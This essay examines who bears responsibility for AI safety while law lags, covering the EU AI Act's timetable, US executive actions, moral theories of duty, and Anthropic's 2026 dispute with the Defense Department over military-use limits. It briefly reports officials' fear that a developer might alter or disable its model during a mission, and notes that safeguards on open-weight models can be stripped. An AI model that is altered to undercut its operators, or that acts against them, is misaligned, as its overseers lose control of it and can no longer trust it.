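# Who is responsible for AI safety while regulation lags: companies, engineers and users

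## How AI deployment got ahead of the law

Companies release AI systems faster than governments write and enforce rules for them. This leaves unclear who must keep the systems safe in the meantime and what they must do. Some people hold that AI companies, their engineers and users must prevent harm without waiting for legislation. Others answer that unenforceable promises are a poor substitute for law and may even delay it.

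A developer trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system into use, such as a hospital that runs one to read X-rays. A user gives the system instructions or relies on its output, as the hospital's radiologist does. The roles can overlap. OpenAI is also a deployer because it runs ChatGPT itself. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time.

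### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the hospital's system misses a tumour and the patient dies. The question "Who is responsible?" can mean who should have prevented the death, who deserves blame for it, or who must pay compensation. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. Blame concerns past harm. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm, and it depends on local law.

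Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and add bare causation as a fourth. They rule out blame or liability for the AI system itself, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and so is not a moral agent, and because no legal system treats it as a legal person. One sense of responsibility can apply without another. A hospital may owe compensation for an employee's mistake even though its managers did nothing wrong. An engineer may have had a duty to test the system but deserve no blame, having tested it properly. Porter and colleagues also propose that an assigned duty should be clear, proportionate to the risk, achievable with the support the person has, and compatible with the person's other duties. An engineer who is ordered to ship on a fixed date and must also make sure the product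 is safe has been given duties that conflict.

Arguments about AI safety often switch between these senses of responsibility. A company's terms of service may make users responsible for checking answers, which shifts liability towards them without giving them any means of checking. A critic may point out that no court would punish a developer for breaking a safety pledge. That shows the developer isn't liable, but leaves open whether it had a duty to keep the pledge.

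### Why law arrives late

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) is a standard account of the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. New technologies arrive at an accelerating rate, while legislatures deadlock, regulations become difficult to change, and courts move slowly. As a result, Marchant argued, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

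*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, gives two examples of obsolete rules in transport law. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many states make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Read literally, these rules exclude crewless ships from maritime law and make it a crime to operate a driverless taxi with nobody inside.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

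Writers on AI often mention the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma together, but the two need different remedies. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would solve the pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to put in the law. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and favoured controls that officials can adjust as evidence comes in. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) has made this hard to do in time. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

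Several more ordinary problems slow governments down, including a shortage of people who understand the technology. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. According to the investigation, the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and its 60-member scientific panel on frontier models dates only from June 2026.

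Procedure takes time too, and not only in parliaments. The European Union's AI Act, which the Commission describes as the first comprehensive law on AI, leans on technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then missed an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline from its research service. One standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. International standards have been no quicker. An AI risk-management standard from the global bodies ISO and IEC took four to five years, which Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called far too long in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). (The ITU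 is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.)

Rivalry between countries is another factor. Parekh reports that in September 2026 European commissioners considered whether tougher rules would be economically and geopolitically damaging if nobody else adopted them. They had not reached a conclusion by the end of the month. President Trump has said that regulation would cede ground to China.

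Lobbying is harder to measure, but some evidence of it is public. A draft US executive order of May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a new frontier model before its developer shared it with outside partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, which is itself a lobbying firm and so well placed to know. Industry asked for a shorter window and the window shrank, but that does not prove lobbying caused the change.

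### The gap on a calendar

The AI Act shows the delay most clearly because each of its stages has a date. The legal dates below come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | EU AI Act | Models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 has been on offer for ten months |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
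| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without enforcement powers | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities |
| June 2026 | | Anthropic releases Fable 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 |
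| July 2026 | Amendment postpones the high-risk duties | |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins for the rules that apply | |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | |

The EU AI Act will have taken seven years and four months to go from proposal to full effect. The more relevant interval is the three years and eight months between the release of ChatGPT and the day the Commission could first penalise the developer of a model like the one behind it. Even then, developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

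The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas. That was only nine days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. The amendment delayed those duties by sixteen months, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by twelve. The missing standards were part of the official reason for the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo had hoped for real changes and concludes that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time.

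### What binds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act now legally binds developers of frontier models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out these duties and a requirement that chatbots tell people they are dealing with a machine. The Act also bans certain practices, including manipulative systems and social scoring. A ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

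The Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to a model, order safety measures, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says officials prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers only if talks fail. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before release. Parekh reports that this exemption made it unclear whether the Act applied to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which involved OpenAI's systems.

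The amendment postponed the part of Europe's law that covers everyday high-risk uses, and that part is still not in force. It covers software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Its duties apply to employers, schools and banks as well as the companies that sell the systems.

The United States has close to the opposite arrangement. It has state laws, the White House accord of September 2026 and Executive Order 14409, but no federal statute on frontier models. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly put off a nearly identical draft in late May.

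Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. Just Security argued that a president who wanted compulsory licensing would need to base it on an existing statute or get a new one from Congress.

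Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which was open to the public. Anthropic had to take the models out of public use until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July.

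The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that, once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, a programme is voluntary in name only. The Center is close to the Democratic Party, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, had already reached the same conclusion on 26 June. Two companies in one summer is thin evidence for a "system", but it is enough to make any developer's lawyer cautious. Export-control law was also an odd tool to use. It is binding, but it exists to regulate transfers to foreigners and contains no standard for whether a model is safe to release.

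Nobody outside a small circle can say what the standard is now. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing to obtain information about it, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are a single voice.)

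China has had binding rules for longer. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Providers are responsible for the content their systems produce, and those whose public services could sway opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated material. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes these rules as a government veto over which AI products citizens may use and what those products may produce.

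The Chinese case shows that a large state can write AI rules in months, but it is weaker evidence that other states could write good safety rules that quickly. Chinese agencies issued the measures themselves, without the parliamentary votes that slow legislation in Brussels and Washington. Much of the measures' content concerns political speech. They apply to services offered to the Chinese public, but not to a model that a company builds and uses only internally.

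No international agreement fills the gaps. AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 produced declarations and company pledges that carry no penalties. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it lets them choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can make rules.

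Prospects for more global governance of AI look poor. According to Parekh, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on the future of European AI policy, most respondents rated robust global governance by the end of the decade as highly desirable but considerably less likely.

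### Slowness and refusal

The word "lag" implies that law is on its way and running late. That fits only part of this record.

Many existing laws apply to AI without mentioning it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that most harms blamed on AI are familiar legal problems in a new form, which negligence and product-liability law can already address. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science, goes further and disputes the idea that law lags behind technology. According to the summary in the You On AI Field Guide's *The Law-Lag Narrative*, she holds that law shapes a technology from the start, and that a society which believes regulation always comes too late has partly given up on regulating. AI did develop under data-protection law, intellectual-property law and export controls. But such general laws mostly set terms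 for AI or determine who pays after an injury, and they rarely specify which tests a developer must run before releasing a model.

Law does not always lag behind technology. One respondent to the European survey called the lag a truism that recent research has questioned, and cited the AI Act as a law written to apply regardless of the technology. The Act partly supports this view, since the Commission proposed it a year and a half before ChatGPT existed. But the Commission wrote the proposal with uses such as facial recognition in mind, and the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Because the legislators acted early and wrongly predicted how the technology would develop, this looks more like Collingridge's dilemma than Marchant's pacing problem.

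Some of the gaps in AI law are deliberate. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* compares a regulator to a business considering an investment. Both can act now or wait for better information, so the option to wait has a value of its own. An essay in Lawfare adds that mistakes in early rules are hard to undo, citing rules that single out AI models by the amount of computing power involved. The AI Act contains such a threshold.

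The comparison with a business is imperfect because a company that puts off an investment bears any loss itself, whereas a regulator's delay harms whoever the technology injures in the meantime. Collingridge's point was that changing course also gets harder every year. Waiting can still be right, but the case for it has to take into account both the injuries and the growing difficulty of changing course.

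The European and American gaps are therefore of different kinds. Europe has written its requirements for high-risk systems but postponed the date they take effect. The US executive branch has refused to regulate. The June order begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump has called AI safety risks a hoax. Congress has neither set rules nor refused to, so its inaction does not give anyone permission. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that Congress has dozens of AI bills before it, and the chairman of the House committee responsible expects no vote before 2027.

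These differences affect what private actors owe. When a law has been written but is not yet in force, a company can already read what its duties will be. A European bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants knows what the Act will require of it in December 2027, so it cannot plausibly claim not to know what careful conduct looks like. If it starts early, it will be making an extra effort only until that date, when its competitors must do the same. It is therefore reasonable to ask a good deal of the bank now.

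When a government refuses to regulate, developers have no agreed text to follow and no date by which to expect one. A developer that wants to act responsibly has to choose its own standard and defend it to people who had no say in it. If it spends three months on safety tests while its rivals spend one, it may remain at a disadvantage for as long as the policy lasts, which limits how much anyone can realistically expect of a company acting alone.

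Companies still have a duty not to harm people when a government refuses to regulate AI. A government that declines to require a safety test hasn't necessarily found the product safe. It may only have decided that a rule would cost too much or would help China. Porter and colleagues treat the duty not to harm others without justification as a moral one that exists apart from any statute, although they concede that it can be unclear how far it extends to the people an AI system affects. Companies also remain free to hold a product back. Those that lobbied against regulation are least able to use its absence as an excuse, since they helped cause it.

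The US government says it will not license AI models, but since June 2026 it has twice decided who could use one. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes this as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. A developer can ask officials what they want and comply. But the public cannot see those requests, so it cannot tell whether a delayed release made anyone safer.

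## The argument that those who can prevent harm must act before the law does

If no enforceable rule covers an AI risk, it may seem that nobody has to do anything about it yet. The opposing argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious harm from AI systems is foreseeable.
2. Governments are not currently preventing it.
3. Some private actors could prevent part of it at reasonable cost to themselves.
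4. Whoever can prevent serious, foreseeable harm at reasonable cost ought to do so when nobody else is preventing it.
5. Those private actors therefore ought to act now.

Under the fourth premise, the ability to prevent harm creates a duty to do so. This resembles a principle the philosopher Peter Singer defended in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though doing so will muddy their clothes. This duty does not depend on whether the law requires a rescue.

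People who reject the conclusion disagree about which premise is false. Those who would wait for better evidence doubt the first. Lawyers who think negligence law already handles AI doubt the second. Developers who fear that less careful rivals would overtake them doubt the third, as do users who cannot check an answer. The economist Milton Friedman and the philosopher Liam Murphy would dispute the fourth, as would critics who say that companies lack the democratic authority to make these decisions.

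### Grounds for the duty

Singer's passer-by is alone at the pond, but with AI several parties could usually help, and each can say that another should act. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the political theorist David Miller asked who must put a bad situation right in such cases, and called this duty remedial responsibility. Several connections can create it, including having caused the situation, having benefited from it and being able to help. Miller doesn't rank these connections. When they apply to different people, he thinks we have to judge how strong each one is in the particular case.

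Miller was mainly concerned with people who are already suffering. Applying the idea to prevention takes some care, because nobody is to blame yet for a harm that hasn't happened, even though someone has already created the risk.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that we owe special duties to our children, patients and friends because their interests are especially vulnerable to what we do. The duty grows stronger the more one party's choices affect the other. By this reasoning, a developer that encourages people to rely on its chatbot for medical advice increases what it owes them, regardless of its terms of service.

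In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young argued that someone who buys a cheap shirt isn't to blame for the sweatshop conditions in which it was made, but that everyone whose ordinary actions keep such a system going shares a responsibility to change it. She called this the social connection model. In this model, how much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. People meet the responsibility mostly by organising, for example to press companies and governments for better rules.

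Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. A man asks whether his mother can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot wrongly says she can, he passes this on, and she suffers internal bleeding. An engineer at the developer had tested the model's medical answers before release.

| Ground | Developer | Engineer | Pharmacy (deployer) | Son (casual user) |
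|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the risk | Strong: trained and sold the model | Weak: one of many who built it | Strong: offered it to patients | Weak: passed on one answer |
| Capacity | Strong: can retrain or withdraw the model | Limited: can test and object | Strong: can send drug questions to a pharmacist | Limited: can ring a pharmacist |
| Knowledge | Strong about the model, weak about these patients | Strong about any flaw found in testing | Strong about medicines, weak about the model | Knows what his mother takes |
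| Benefit | Revenue from many customers | Salary, perhaps shares | Lower staff costs | A quick answer |
| Dependence of others | Broad: everyone who uses the model | Strong if nobody else knows of the flaw | Strong: patients trust a pharmacy | Narrow: one person, who trusts him |

The developer has the heaviest duty overall, since it created the risk and can reduce it for every customer at once. But the pharmacy has the heaviest duty on drug interactions, because it chose to let a chatbot answer questions about them and employs people who know the right answers.

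The engineer's duty depends almost entirely on what she knows. If her tests showed that the model gives unsafe answers about blood thinners, and her managers don't know, every patient depends on her to report it. On Goodin's account, she has a strong duty to do so, and engineers' professional codes would support this. After she reports it, most of the duty to fix the problem lies with the people who can delay the release.

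The son should have rung a pharmacist, but nobody could reasonably expect him to test the model. Young would assign him, like everyone else who uses medical chatbots, a small share of the responsibility for pressing for safer ones. Much of ordinary users' responsibility before a law exists is therefore to demand one.

Because Miller offers no formula for the weights, the developer can blame the pharmacy for what it knew about its patients, and the pharmacy can blame the developer for what it knew about the model. But one party's carelessness doesn't reduce the other's duty. Passing on information also takes little effort, so a developer that knows its model is unreliable about drug interactions has almost no excuse for not telling the pharmacy.

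### The precedent from human rights

Companies had already faced a similar question over factories and mines in countries whose governments failed to protect workers or local people. In June 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a separate responsibility to respect them, even if the state can't or won't meet its duty. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law, so a factory owner who locks a fire exit fails to meet it even if the country has no fire code.

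The Principles ask companies to look for harm they might cause or contribute to, prevent it and account for how they dealt with it. Companies should also try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through their business relationships, so a developer could not ignore how the pharmacy uses its model.

Ruggie refused to go further and hold companies responsible for whatever they had the power to influence, which could have made them answerable for abuses unrelated to their business. The Principles are therefore a good precedent for a duty on companies that create or sell a risk, but a poor one for the claim that AI companies must solve a problem simply because they have the money and talent to do it. They are also soft law, which creates no new legal obligations. Governments agreed on the standard, but their agreement doesn't show how many companies meet it.

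### Who makes the argument about AI

In *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, a Newsweek opinion piece, Wray (2026) argues that safety too often becomes urgent only after something has gone wrong. Wray wants developers to publish meaningful safety evaluations, limit what AI systems may do on their own and cooperate on standards across borders. Wray also says policymakers must demand transparency and accountability.

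Wray cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that harm is foreseeable. The index counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These incidents show that things are going wrong, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean the systems are becoming more dangerous, since the count would also rise if more people used AI or reported its failures.

Wray's other main source is more useful for deciding when a developer must act. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer loses most of its power to prevent harm once it releases such a model, so it has to take precautions before then. Wray runs a firm that advises on AI governance and would presumably gain if companies took this advice, though that doesn't make it wrong.

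Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used the argument to defend his company's decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes emails he sent to the US Department of Defense about limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic told the department that AI makes far more intrusive monitoring of Americans possible and that the law has no answer to this yet, which is the argument's second premise. Amodei based the proposed limits on the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, in effect treating that knowledge as a reason it had a duty to act. He said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations.

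### Friedman's objection

Milton Friedman argued in "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", a 1970 essay for the New York Times Magazine, that a manager works for the company's owners and owes them as much profit as the rules of society allow. In his view, a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's own interest justifies is spending other people's money. Friedman compared this to a tax imposed and spent by someone whom no voter had chosen. By the same reasoning, a developer that delays a profitable model for three months of optional tests is taxing its shareholders.

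Friedman's rules included "ethical custom" as well as law. If ethical custom forbids exposing strangers to serious danger for profit, managers must obey it, and his objection applies to corporate charity but not to precautions. His pollution example suggests that he read the phrase more narrowly. Even so, giving shareholders' money to a good cause is different from refusing to make money for them by endangering people.

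His division of labour also assumes that the government sets adequate rules, which contradicts the second premise. Friedman answered that people who want stricter rules should persuade their fellow citizens, and that if they fail, they shouldn't get their way through company managers instead. That is a fair reply where the public has considered a risk and decided to accept it. It is much weaker where the risk is too new for the public to have considered, or where only the developer has seen the test results.

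Some owners have also agreed to the spending. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that shareholders care about more than money, and that a company can often avoid a harm more cheaply than its shareholders could repair it afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Investors in such a company have little reason to complain when it pursues that purpose, although they can still complain if it does so badly.

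Friedman did not object to people spending their own money and time on causes they believe in. So his objection doesn't apply to ordinary users, and it applies to engineers only when they act on the company's behalf.

### Taking up the slack

Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are passing by. Each adult could easily save one child, but one walks away. Philosophers disagree about whether the other must then save both, which they call "taking up the slack". Their disagreement bears on how much a company owes when a government or a rival fails to do its part.

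In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy treated the duty to help others as a shared project. He thinks nobody has to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone did their share. Otherwise, those who do their share would have to make up for those who don't.

Anja Karnein took the other side in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014). She accepted that the arrangement is unfair to the adult who stays, but regarded this as a matter between the two adults. The second child had no part in the unfairness and shouldn't die because of it. The adult who stays has a legitimate complaint against the one who left, but the complaint doesn't justify leaving too.

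Miller's view was closer to Murphy's. In "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011), he argued that justice doesn't require people who have done their fair share to do other people's shares too, even if they have humanitarian reasons to help. An AI company can therefore have a duty because of the connections Miller describes, but his view of fairness limits how much it must do.

Karnein's position is more persuasive in the pond example, where the extra burden is small and the child can't wait, but Murphy's is more persuasive when others fail to do their part for years. A company that permanently paid for work its government had abandoned could reasonably ask when its obligation would end.

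Much of what people ask of AI developers, however, is the developers' own responsibility rather than slack left by others. A developer that checks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon is dealing with a risk it created. It would owe that check even if every government did its job perfectly. Murphy's limit applies to helping others, so a developer can't use it to justify releasing a dangerous product when regulators are absent.

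Defending a country's critical software comes closer to taking up slack left by others, because governments normally do this work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. The case is still mixed. The software had weaknesses before Mythos existed, but Anthropic built a model that is unusually good at exploiting them, so it would be hard to describe the whole programme as a favour to the government.

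### Who gave the company the right to decide?

The consent of a company's owners doesn't give it a mandate from the public. When a developer decides which uses of its model are too dangerous, it affects millions of people who can't vote it out. Critics conclude that elected governments should make such decisions, even if they act slowly. They accept that somebody ought to prevent the harm, but deny that being able to prevent it gives a company the right to decide how.

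A developer can answer that it has to decide something, since releasing a model without limits is also a choice that nobody voted for. This answer works well enough when the government has no position, but it is less convincing when officials answerable to an elected president have told the company what they want and the company refuses. That happened in 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

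US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using AI to kill without human control. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military was using the model.

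In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

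On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. His department's officials feared that a company with such strong objections might alter or disable Claude during a mission. They also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

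Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the democratic objection most clearly. Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks it can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because decisions about war belong to people who are accountable to the public.

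Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic held a veto only if the department couldn't buy elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic was only declining to take part, which Thayer allows. But the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military couldn't do without Claude. If so, Thayer's objection is strong, because a supplier that nobody can replace does make policy through its contracts. The department could hardly maintain, though, that Anthropic was both essential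 and a danger to its systems.

If other vendors would supply the same capability without limits, Anthropic's refusal may have prevented very little harm. The company would then have a good argument for refusing to take part in the harm itself, but a much weaker one from the third premise, which is about prevention. The refusal did make the dispute public. Voters and members of Congress learned that the department wanted these limits removed, and they can act on that.

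Thayer's point about embedding also has some merit. Soldiers who rely on a system are vulnerable to its maker, so on Goodin's account the maker owes them more. The maker must not withdraw the system suddenly, but it doesn't have to supply it for every purpose forever. An orderly transfer to another vendor would have met the duty.

Hegseth has a claim to democratic authority that Amodei lacks, because he answers to an elected president. But the "any lawful use" requirement came from a memorandum that Hegseth issued in January 2026, which has less democratic weight than a statute that Congress had debated and passed. The UN Guiding Principles also apply when a company's customer is a state. Under them, a developer that expects a government to use its product to violate people's privacy should try to prevent this, and consider ending the relationship if it can't. On surveillance, Anthropic did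 roughly what the Principles recommend.

### What the courts have decided

Two courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair process.

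The timing of one email supports her reading. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the under secretary whose memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The majority held that the Act doesn't require bad intentions and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic couldn't turn Claude off remotely, but it would train every future version, and the majority thought the department could reasonably worry about what it might build in. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to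 punish it for publicly advocating AI regulation.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels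 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. But the appeals ruling changes how much such limits cost a company, which matters because the third premise covers only harm that a company can prevent at reasonable cost. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. A large developer with many other customers might be able to take that risk, but a small one that depends on defence contracts probably couldn't, and it would be hard to blame it for accepting the terms.

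## The argument that private standards and auditors can do much of the law's work

Anthropic wrote its own limits on military use and had to defend them alone. A company that follows a standard shared with its competitors is in a stronger position, because they bear the same burden and nobody can accuse it of inventing the rule. Supporters of soft law, which includes shared standards, codes and pledges, think it can protect people for years before a legislature acts and still provide some of that protection afterwards.

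### The case for soft law

Gary Marchant, who wrote the standard account of the pacing problem, is also one of soft law's main defenders. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to wait that long for AI.

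Soft law is quick because its writers don't need a parliamentary majority. They can try a rule, revise it and drop it if it fails. They can also bring in experts from several countries and write rules for all those countries. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* gives the example of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted principles for AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024 after consulting officials, academics and companies. More than 40 countries have endorsed the principles.

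Endorsing a principle is easy, so people also need a reason to obey it. Marchant's best example comes from stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in the top journals must show that they followed the field's agreed standards. Researchers need to publish, so they have a strong reason to comply even though no court is involved. Marchant calls this indirect enforcement and thinks insurers could do something similar by refusing to cover companies that ignore a standard.

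Such enforcement is uncommon in AI. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, his colleague at Arizona State University, collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that public bodies created 36% of them, so soft law is not just industry regulating itself. But only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of implementation or enforcement, and even that figure overstates enforcement because it includes internal committees and procedures that no outsider could invoke.

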